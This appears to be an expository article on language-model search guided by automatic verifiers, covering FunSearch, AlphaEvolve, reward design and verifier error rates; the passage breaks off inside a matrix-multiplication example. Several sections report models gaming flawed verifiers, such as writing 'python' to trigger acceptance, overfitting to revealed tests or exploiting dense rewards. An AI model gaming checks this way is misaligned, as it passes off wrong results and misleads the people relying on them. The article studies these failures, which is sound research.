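# Automatic verifiers as the reward in language-model search for algorithms and circuits

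## How a language model and an automatic verifier search together

Verifier-guided search is a method for finding algorithms, circuits, mathematical constructions and proofs by computer. A language model, which is a neural network trained on a large amount of text and code, writes many attempts at a problem. An ordinary program, the verifier, tests each attempt and discards the ones that fail. The better of the remaining attempts go back to the language model as material for new ones, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Language models often write answers that look right but are wrong, which matters less than usual here because the verifier checks every attempt.

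The language model is the *proposer*, and each output it writes is a *candidate*. The *specification* states exactly what a correct candidate must do and how to score it. The *verifier* is the program that accepts or rejects a candidate under that specification, and the *score* is a number, such as a gate count or a running time, that ranks the accepted ones.

Before language models, researchers in genetic programming evolved programs through random edits, and they had to design the permitted edits by hand for each new problem. A language model instead proposes changes that resemble what a human programmer might try. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early success of evolving programs with a language model, a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch that improved a record in pure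 mathematics. How far such results amount to automated research depends on what the verifier checked and how much of the answer people or the model's training data had already supplied.

### Cap sets, and why they are easy to check

The record concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct lists sum to zero in every coordinate when arithmetic wraps around at 3. If the lists are treated as points in an $n$-dimensional space with this arithmetic, the condition means that no three points in the collection lie on a line. The card game SET is the four-dimensional case. Its 81 cards are the points, and the largest collection with no valid triple has 20 cards.

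Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension six. Dimension eight has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points. Fawzi (2026), one of FunSearch's authors, counts about seven million forbidden triples among them in the lecture slides *FunSearch*. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension eight had 496 points.

Suppose someone offers a set of 512 points. For any two distinct points $x$ and $y$, exactly one third point would complete a forbidden triple, namely $z = -(x+y)$ with arithmetic modulo 3. If $x$ has a 0 in some coordinate and $y$ has a 1, then $z$ must have a 2 there; if both have a 1, so must $z$. The verifier therefore has no need to go through all 22 million triples. It takes each pair, computes $z$, and looks up whether $z$ is in the set:

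$$\binom{512}{2} = \frac{512 \times 511}{2} = 130{,}816 \text{ pair checks.}$$

A laptop runs this check in well under a second. If no lookup finds its point, the computation proves that the set is a cap set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) also explains, in the language of logic, that a finite computation can check the claim about one specific set of 512 points. Finding such a set is harder, because there are about $10^{779}$ ways to pick 512 points out of 6,561, according to *X-evolve* (2025), a later system for the same problem.

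### One turn of the loop

FunSearch starts from a specification that the user writes as code. For cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a short function, `evaluate`, that both verifies and scores a set. It returns the number of points if the set is a cap set and nothing otherwise.

The user also supplies a starting candidate, a program that is mostly a fixed skeleton. The skeleton ranks all the points by priority, then goes down the ranking and adds each point that does not complete a line with points already chosen. The language model rewrites only the `priority` function, which takes a point and returns a number. The first version returns 0 for every point.

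FunSearch prompts the language model with two earlier priority functions, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third, and the model writes the third function's body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google code model, without training it further on the problem, and drew on the order of a million samples. They chose a fast model over a slower, more capable one and found that the results did not depend much on the choice.

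An evaluator then runs the finished program in the dimensions of interest. It discards any program that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or produces invalid output, and stores the rest in a database with their scores. Wrong answers are rare here because, as Fawzi points out, the skeleton's greedy procedure guarantees a cap set whatever the priorities are. A poor priority function gives a small cap set, so the evaluator separates good functions from bad ones mostly by score.

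What remains is to choose which candidates to vary next. Always taking the best one tends to get the search stuck on a program that no small edit improves. FunSearch therefore splits its population into separate "islands" that evolve independently. Within an island it groups programs that have identical scores on all inputs, and picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

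The system picks among the groups almost evenly when the temperature $T$ is high, and nearly always picks the top group when it is low. Within a group, it is more likely to pick shorter programs. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and reseeds each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

Four of 140 such runs found a cap set of 512 points in dimension eight. One verified set is enough to prove that a cap set of this size exists, however many runs fail. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) still lists 512 as the best known size in dimension eight, and describes a new record set in dimension nine whose three parallel layers hold 512, 80 and 512 points. Both 512-point layers are FunSearch's set, up to a linear change of coordinates.

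### Searching for a program instead of the object

FunSearch prompts the model to write a program that generates the 512 points instead of listing them directly, and this changes what the search is likely to find. A short program can only describe an object with some regularity, so a preference for short programs relies on the best object being regular. When it is, the program can be much shorter than a list of the object's elements. For example, FunSearch found a program of a few lines that generates a collection of 237,984 vectors.

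People can also read the programs that the search finds, which helped with the second cap-set result. Let $c_n$ be the size of the largest cap set in dimension $n$. Mathematicians want to know the growth rate $C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$, which was known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756 when the work began. Lower bounds on $C$ come from "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch first found one that raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the code and noticed that it treated certain triples of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the search with a human reading of the program.

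Later work has improved this bound, but not the 512. *X-evolve* raised the bound to 2.2203 with a similar search in higher dimensions, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) has since raised it above 2.2292.

### Verifier, score and judge

It helps to write the two functions separately, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, do. Let $v(x)$ be 1 if candidate $x$ is valid and 0 if it is not, and let $s(x)$ be its score. The search returns the best score among the valid candidates it has evaluated:

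$$s^* = \max_{x \,:\, v(x)=1} s(x).$$

The result's correctness depends entirely on the condition under the maximum. A mistake in $v$ can make the search select a candidate that does not work at all, whereas a mistake in $s$ puts good candidates in the wrong order.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate that meets it. A *false positive* is an incorrect candidate that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. The pair check for cap sets is both sound and complete. The surrounding system is not complete, because its time limit rejects slow programs that would eventually print an excellent cap set. Designers readily accept false negatives, since they only make the search miss good candidates.

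The score also guides the search. If every failed candidate gets the same score, the population holds no information about which ones came close. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a "rich" score rather than a yes-or-no signal, and they put theorem proving outside its scope for that reason. A proof checker, software that checks each step of a formal proof, is an excellent verifier, but it doesn't by itself show how close a failed proof came.

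A language model can also act as a *judge*, which reads a candidate and gives an opinion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees and uses "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without them. Many search systems contain both. A judge may decide, for example, whether a candidate is simple enough to keep or different enough to be worth running. It can then reject a good candidate or steer the search badly, but it cannot make a wrong answer count as correct as long as the verifier must still accept that answer.

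### AlphaEvolve and its open relatives

FunSearch could change only one Python function of ten or twenty lines, inside a skeleton that a person had to devise. Google DeepMind loosened these limits in a successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user marks blocks of code anywhere in a file as open to change, and the language model proposes search-and-replace edits that specify the exact lines to remove and their replacements. Candidates can run to hundreds of lines in any programming language. An edit can change several components at once, so the system can rewrite a whole optimisation method, where FunSearch rewrote one formula inside a method.

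AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower, to produce occasional better ones. Its prompts contain much more than the two earlier functions in FunSearch's prompts, including instructions, past results and relevant papers. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve gets better results with stronger language models, which FunSearch did not.

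AlphaEvolve can evaluate one candidate for hours on many processors, whereas FunSearch was limited to about twenty minutes on one. To avoid long evaluations of weak candidates, AlphaEvolve can run tests from easiest to hardest and drop a candidate that does badly on the early ones. It can also track several scores at once. This helps with problems that have several goals, but Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often help even when only one matters. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different measures tend to be built differently, which makes the material in the prompts more varied.

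The system also allows the evolved program to be either a direct construction of the object, as in FunSearch, or a search routine that receives the best object so far and a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric answers and that evolved search routines suit the rest.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closed, but others have built open-source systems like it. OpenEvolve, which Sharma released in 2025, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve and now serves as a common baseline. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a separate open-source framework designed to need fewer samples. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes three changes to the loop. One option for choosing parents favours high-scoring programs that have produced few offspring. A filter compares each new program with the existing ones before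 running it, and has a language model assess near-duplicates. The system also sends more of its calls to whichever of its language models has recently produced larger improvements.

The showcase problem for these systems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.635982 after only 150 samples, beating AlphaEvolve's first published total of 2.635862. Several later systems stop at 2.635983, so the problem can still be used to compare systems by how few samples they need, but no longer by how good a solution they can find.

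### Selecting candidates or training the model

In all the systems described so far, the language model's weights stay fixed during the search. A valid candidate's reward is its score, and an invalid candidate gets none. The reward determines which candidates survive and appear in later prompts. Reinforcement learning on a single problem also uses the reward to adjust the model's weights during the search, so that the model becomes more likely to write candidates like those that scored well.

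The fullest account comes from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They ran an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts each, and updated it after every round, at a cost of around $500 per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. That is the wrong target for a search that will keep one candidate and discard the rest. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 is a discovery, yet it hardly moves an average. They therefore weight each attempt $a$, with reward $R(a)$, by

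$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, an attempt with reward 2 counts about twenty times as much as one with reward 1. As $\beta$ grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward. $\beta$ varies with the starting candidate because no constant value worked well across tasks.

Training the model does not replace the stored population. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested training and the stored population separately on a GPU program used in protein-structure prediction, with the same number of attempts in each test. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each test. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

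| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trains during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone gave almost no improvement. Reusing earlier candidates alone gave most of it, but only the combination beat the human programmers. The training objective also mattered. With reuse, training on the average reward gave 1,986, barely better than no training. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker variants, but the gaps are wide.

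Their comparison with OpenEvolve is less conclusive. On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, where lower is better, OpenEvolve reached 0.380965, while sampling the model 25,600 times without evolution reached 0.380906. However, OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer, so this result is a poor test of evolutionary search in general. OpenEvolve did beat plain sampling on two related problems.

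Training is known to make the model's proposals more alike. *HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on the reward, but counters this effect by selecting parent candidates on both their reward and their distance from the most similar other candidates. With a model of 14 billion parameters, it too reached 2.635983 on the circle problem.

Another difficulty is that the reward is a single number covering both an idea and its execution. A promising plan with a bug in it gets no reward, and training then pushes the model away from the plan. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes a change in natural language, a large fixed model writes the code, and only the small model learns from the reward. On a task of packing irregular shapes, this method scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for training the large model directly, and cost about 58%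 less.

It is unsettled whether the model's weights need to change during the search. Liu and colleagues kept the model fixed and had it write notes on practical lessons from failures and the ideas behind past improvements, which they then included in later prompts. On five mathematical problems, this beat the published results of weight training, and it used 83 to 85% less computation where they measured it. Adding training on top of the notes made the results worse on both problems where they tried it. But the margins are thin. On the Erdős problem, the larger model reached 0.380862 with notes and 0.380876 with training, and the training figures come from earlier papers rather than side-by-side runs. These results give reason to doubt that training is necessary for results of this kind, but they don't show which method would do better on a harder problem.

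## Why a search magnifies a verifier's errors

The reward is only as good as the verifier that produces it, whether the search uses it to pick the parents of the next candidates or to adjust the model's weights. Even a verifier that wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand may be close to useless in a search, because almost all the candidates it receives are wrong, and the search then keeps whichever accepted candidate scores highest.

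In most of these systems the reward is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, times the score:

$$R(x) = V(x) \times s(x).$$

*Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) describes a search for physics software in which fixed correctness checks and a stated objective are both outside the files that the proposer can edit.

Let $c$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A complete verifier has $c = 1$, and a sound one has $f = 0$.

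### How many accepted candidates are correct

Suppose a share $p$ of all proposals is correct. Out of $N$ proposals, the verifier accepts about $Npc$ correct ones and $N(1-p)f$ wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

If one in 10,000 proposals is correct ($p = 0.0001$), a million proposals contain 100 correct candidates. A verifier that accepts every correct candidate ($c = 1$) and one in 1,000 wrong ones ($f = 0.001$) will accept those 100 and about 1,000 of the 999,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted candidates are correct. The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

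The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{accepted and wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c}{f}.$$

Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $c/f$, which is 1,000 here, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. For 99% of the accepted candidates to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about one in a million. Ordinary software tests have a much higher $f$. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the public tests for a set of programming problems caught 82 to 91% of the wrong programs, which puts $f$ between 9% and 18%. Even at 9%, with the same $p$, only about one accepted candidate in 900 would be correct. Rejection by such tests is good evidence that a program is wrong, much stronger than the evidence a pass gives that it is right.

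If a second check's errors were independent of the first's, and each check passed one wrong candidate in a thousand, the two together would pass one in a million, and the 9% would become 99%. In practice, checks tend to accept the same wrong candidates. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase than for correct answers. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

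### What more searching can and cannot fix

The number of proposals, $N$, cancels out of the share above, so a longer search does not improve it. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted candidate. If $A = pc + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given proposal, the chance of submitting a correct candidate after $N$ independent proposals is

$$S_N = \frac{pc}{A}\left(1 - (1-A)^N\right).$$

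The bracket tends to 1 as $N$ grows, leaving the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The table applies the formula to three verifiers with $p = 0.0001$.

| Verifier | 1,000 proposals | 10,000 proposals | 100,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete ($c=1$, $f=0$) | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| Sound, rejects half of the correct candidates ($c=0.5$, $f=0$) | 4.9% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
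| Complete, accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000 ($c=1$, $f=0.001$) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With $f = 0$, the search needs $1/(pc)$ proposals on average to find a correct candidate that the verifier accepts. Rejecting half of the correct candidates doubles that number and does no other harm. The search fails, however, if the verifier rejects every correct candidate, as a time limit would if all the correct programs were slow. With $f = 0.001$, the search stalls at 9% regardless of how much computation it uses.

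This is why a stricter verifier is often better, even if it rejects more good candidates. A change that halves $c$ and cuts $f$ to a tenth makes the odds five times better, but it only helps if the search can make the extra attempts needed. Iyengar's data include a coding agent whose patches for real software issues went through a language-model verifier. With one attempt per issue, the verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there was nothing to replace them. A planner fitted to the data used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on.

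### The highest score picks out the errors

A real search submits the candidate with the best score rather than a random one. This usually magnifies the effect of the verifier's errors, because candidates that violate the correctness constraint can score better than any that satisfy it. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged is faster than every correct sorting program, and a set of points that contains a few forbidden lines can be larger than any cap set.

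Suppose that 1% of the false positives in the earlier example score better than any correct candidate could. A million proposals then produce about ten of them, and they fill the top ten places. The 100 correct candidates are in the database, but the search doesn't report one. More generally, if $q$ is the chance that a proposal is wrong, accepted and better than any correct candidate, the search has found at least one such proposal with probability

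$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

Here $q$ is about 0.00001. The probability is 1% after a thousand proposals, 63% after a hundred thousand, and above 99.99% after a million. A search that picks at random from the accepted candidates levels off at 9%, while one that picks the top-scoring candidate approaches zero.

A search does not always magnify a verifier's errors. The effect depends on the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores, which Iyengar notes can be higher or lower than the average among all accepted candidates. One combined score picked correct answers to the mathematics problems 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions, the same score was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge call.

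Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when more samples start to hurt. They treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, then the means decide small samples and the spreads decide large ones. When wrong candidates score lower on average but vary more, selection improves at first and later deteriorates. Let $d$ be the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations. The best wrong score catches up at roughly

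$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}$$

samples. With means of 12 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $d$ is 4 and $n^*$ is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues have in mind reward models, where the score is the only evidence of correctness. In a search with a separate verifier, the contest takes place among the accepted candidates. By the same reasoning, a smaller $f$ thins out the wrong side and delays the crossover, but only $f = 0$ removes it.

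The same problem arises when the verifier scores candidates on only a sample of cases. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) reports that a program evolved against a sample of test circuits earned a reward of 0.36 on that sample but −0.08 on the complete suite.

### Resampling against unit tests, and the replies

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why there is a limit to how much a weak model can gain by retrying until its program passes the tests. Many researchers hoped at the time that this would let a weak model match a strong one. In their experiments, models of varying strength wrote programs for two standard sets of coding problems. The verifier was the problems' original unit tests, which check a program on a handful of inputs. Programs were counted as correct only if they also passed a much larger set of hidden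 tests.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases, a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, was more likely to be correct than a weaker model's program that had passed the tests. In those cases, the weaker model cannot catch up no matter how many attempts it makes. Some of the false positives were mundane. One program converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

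Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when releasing a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. It was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation is free. This is because problems differ in difficulty. The model solves easy problems within a few tries, so the ones still unsolved after many tries are mostly hard. For these, $p$ is low, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern when human experts re-examined solutions to mathematics problems that a verifier had accepted. The share of false positives was 28% for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Open research problems are far harder than even the hardest of these.

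The models in the 2024 experiments are out of date, but the ceiling comes from arithmetic and applies to any proposer. Better proposers raise both $p$ and $f$. Iyengar measured $f$ for 17 models on one of the same problem sets and found that it climbed from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a fixed set of tests catches fewer of them. This fits with Stroebl's result, because a strong model also makes far fewer mistakes. In a search, a verifier's error rate measured with last year's proposer is therefore a poor guide to its error rate with this year's.

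Results on training are more encouraging. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which a model learned to program from unit tests whose verdicts were sometimes flipped at random. The model's best average test reward was 0.892 when the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, but other studies have found similar tolerance.

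The errors of real verifiers are rarely random, however. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty verifier. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and training was only delayed. When it accepted any answer that was merely close, $f$ rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that this last fault reduced correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate, because random errors mostly slow training, while false positives that the model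 can learn to trigger can ruin it.

That conclusion is less reassuring for a search for a single discovery than for ordinary training. Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes largely cancel, but a search reports one candidate, and one mistaken verdict is enough to put a wrong candidate at the top. Random errors are at least easy to address by rerunning the check before believing the result, but systematic errors have no such easy remedy and can spread even when the model's weights stay fixed. Once a high-scoring false positive enters the population, it appears in later prompts, and the proposer writes variations on it that are likely to pass because of the same verifier error. The formulas above understate this effect because they assume independent proposals.

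### The price of strictness

These are all reasons to use sound verifiers, but their yes-or-no answers give the search no direction until a proposal passes. Theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. If each proposal has probability $p = 0.0001$ of being correct, a batch of 512 has about a 5% chance of containing a correct one. In the other 95% of batches, every reward is zero, and the usual training methods do not change the model because they compare candidates within a batch.

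Suppose a solution needs two separate insights, and the proposer has a 1% chance of finding each. Finding both in one proposal takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the search could identify a candidate with one insight and build on it, it would need about 150 attempts: about 50 to find the first insight and 100 more to find the other. The remedies for sparse rewards are all meant to save some of these attempts, but they differ in whether they reintroduce false positives.

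The safest way to guide the search is to start from a valid solution. If the search begins with a correct but slow program, $V(x)$ is already 1 and the score supplies the direction. The condition for acceptance never changes, so this adds no false positives. However, it requires a problem where a poor solution is easy to write down and small changes can improve it. An unproved theorem doesn't qualify, because there is no valid proof to start from. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They began with simple programs and mostly evolved routines that improve the best construction found so far. They report that AlphaEvolve excels when the score is smooth and sometimes struggles otherwise.

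Partial credit, such as a reward for the share of tests a candidate passes, is riskier than all-or-nothing reward because being nearly right becomes a target in itself. *Beyond Binary* (2026) points out that a plain pass rate can misdirect the search because it gives every test the same weight, although some tests are much harder than others. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model had to refute false theorems by giving an example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion. Partial credit for meeting the assumptions left the success rate almost unchanged, at 0.502 against 0.497 for all-or-nothing reward. However, it led the model to decline to answer less often and to produce more examples that met the assumptions but refuted nothing.

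Researchers disagree about whether to give partial credit. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a plain right-or-wrong reward for physics problems, arguing that the model can exploit the extra terms in a denser reward. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) argues that strict rules are too brittle where correctness is hard to check, and adds a reward model's graded scores. When the goal of a search is one correct result, much of the dispute disappears if partial credit, like a language-model judge's opinion, is used only to choose which candidates to vary, and an unchanged verifier still decides which candidate to report. Using the partial score for that final decision as well brings back false positives.

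The same division works for checks that are too slow to run on everything. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes. The key quantity is a code's distance, which determines how many errors it can withstand. Estimating the distance takes 30 to 60 seconds, and calculating it exactly takes about ten minutes per code. The early searches ranked candidates by the estimate alone, and the later ones added the exact calculation to make the score reflect a code's true quality.

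Error messages and counterexamples leave the reward unchanged and add information to the next prompt. A compiler's message can point to the line that failed, but a proof tool's message is often vaguer. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that such feedback is frequently too coarse to show why a proof failed, so it supplies counterexamples instead, which are specific inputs on which the candidate goes wrong. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the classical method built on this idea, a generator proposes a program, the verifier returns an input that breaks it, and the next proposal must handle that input too.

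Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tried this on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The verifier compared the proposed pattern with the target over all possible strings and returned strings on which they disagreed. On the hardest tasks in two collections, their full method raised the success rate from 3.2% to 38.1% in one and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other. *AutoCedar* (2026), which applies the method to access-control rules, notes that a language model may repeat a past failure, while a classical generator permanently rules each one out. Liu and colleagues therefore recheck every new proposal against all earlier counterexamples before sending it to the verifier.

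They also found that the models often wrote overly specific patterns that fitted the examples they had seen. An exact verifier still rejects such a pattern, because it fails on some other string. But when the verifier is a fixed list of tests, every counterexample reveals one of them, and a proposer that has seen them all can write a program that handles only those inputs. Counterexamples then raise $f$ during the search. The obvious precaution is to keep some tests out of the feedback and use them only for the final decision.

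### The gap between specification and intention

Even a sound verifier guarantees only that a candidate meets the specification, which may differ from what the people who wrote it wanted. It can therefore still accept false positives, in the sense of candidates that meet every stated condition but are worthless. The earlier arithmetic applies to these too, with "correct" replaced by "wanted". Selection by score can also favor them, because a candidate that violates a constraint someone forgot to write down will often score better than one that respects it.

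Proof checkers are the clearest case because they come closest to perfect soundness. Gupta and Joshi write that Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for instance, any conclusion follows from them, so the checker correctly accepts a proof even though the statement is empty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, ranging from empty statements like these to unprovable ones.

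When the proposer writes its own checks, they can miss the same requirements that its solution misses. In *VERAS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent that had to schedule 36 operations, some of which needed a robotic instrument shared by several rooms. The agent's program did not account for the sharing and booked the instrument for overlapping operations. The agent's checks did not account for it either, so the schedule passed. Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error. To address it, they rebuild the checks from the original task description and have a separate agent, with no memory of the first one's work, look for requirements that the checks leave out. This can catch a requirement missing from the checks, but not one missing from the task description.

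Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve describe the same dependence. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) calls correctness "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

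Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) point out in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that letting a search improve its own objective only moves the problem up a level, since something must then judge the objectives. In their search for better methods of solving logic puzzles, language models wrote 42 objectives, and the system ranked candidate methods by a vote that gave more weight to objectives that agreed with the rest. This protects against one bad objective but not against a mistake that most of them share. It is also unclear how much the vote helped. With a single objective written by an expert, one run solved puzzles of up to 2,560 variables and another stopped at 640, while a run with the full voting system reached 1,280.

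For some research, nobody could write the specification in advance. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call this the verifier gap. They distinguish it from cases where the standard is clear but slow to apply, as in a drug trial. Entropy, for example, proved its worth through theories and technologies that did not exist when physicists introduced the concept, so no test at the time could have measured its full value. They suggest that human scientists cope in part because many of them follow their curiosity in directions that look unpromising by current standards, and it becomes clear later which directions mattered.

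## Exact verification by enumeration, algebra, solvers and proof checkers

Enumeration, algebra, solvers and proof checkers can cover every possible input instead of a sample, which gives them a false-positive rate of zero relative to the specification. They differ in which problems they can handle and in what else must be correct before their verdicts can be trusted.

Enumeration is the simplest method of exact verification. The verifier runs the candidate on every possible input and compares each output with the right answer. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible inputs, which a computer can try in a moment. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$, which would take nearly 600 years to check at a billion per second.

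A theorem can sometimes reduce the number of inputs that must be tested. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of operations, each of which compares two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers. A network for 16 numbers therefore needs 65,536 tests, instead of one for each of about 21 trillion orderings. But the theorem doesn't apply to other kinds of program. A program that counts the zeros in its input, prints that many zeros and fills the rest with ones will pass all 65,536 tests and fail on almost any other list. The tests are therefore sufficient only if the candidate is known to be a fixed sequence of these compare-and-swap operations.

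### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

Enumeration is impossible for matrix multiplication, because the entries can be any numbers at all. Algebra turns the question into a finite one. The standard method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, $A$ and $B$, uses eight multiplications of entries. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
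m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

Additions then give the entries of the product $C = AB$:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
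\end{aligned}$$

Any method of this form amounts to three tables of coefficients. For product number $r$, let $u^{(r)}_{ij}$ be the coefficient of $a_{ij}$ in the first bracket, $v^{(r)}_{kl}$ the coefficient of $b_{kl}$ in the second, and $w^{(r)}_{mn}$ the coefficient with which the product enters $c_{mn}$. The method is correct exactly when, for every choice of an entry of $A$, an entry of $B$ and an entry of $C$,

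$$\sum_r u^{(r)}_{ij}\, v^{(r)}_{kl}\, w^{(r)}_{mn} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=m,\ j=k \text{ and } l=n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

There are $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ such equations. Mathematicians call the block of 64 target values a tensor, and they call a set of coefficients that reproduces it a tensor decomposition. The decomposition has one term for each multiplication.

For example, $c_{11}$ should contain $a_{11}b_{11}$ exactly once. Of the four products in $c_{11}$, only $m_1$ contains that term, so the equation reads $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. On the other hand, $c_{11}$ should not contain $a_{22}b_{22}$ at all. Here $m_1$ contributes it once and $m_7$ takes it away again:

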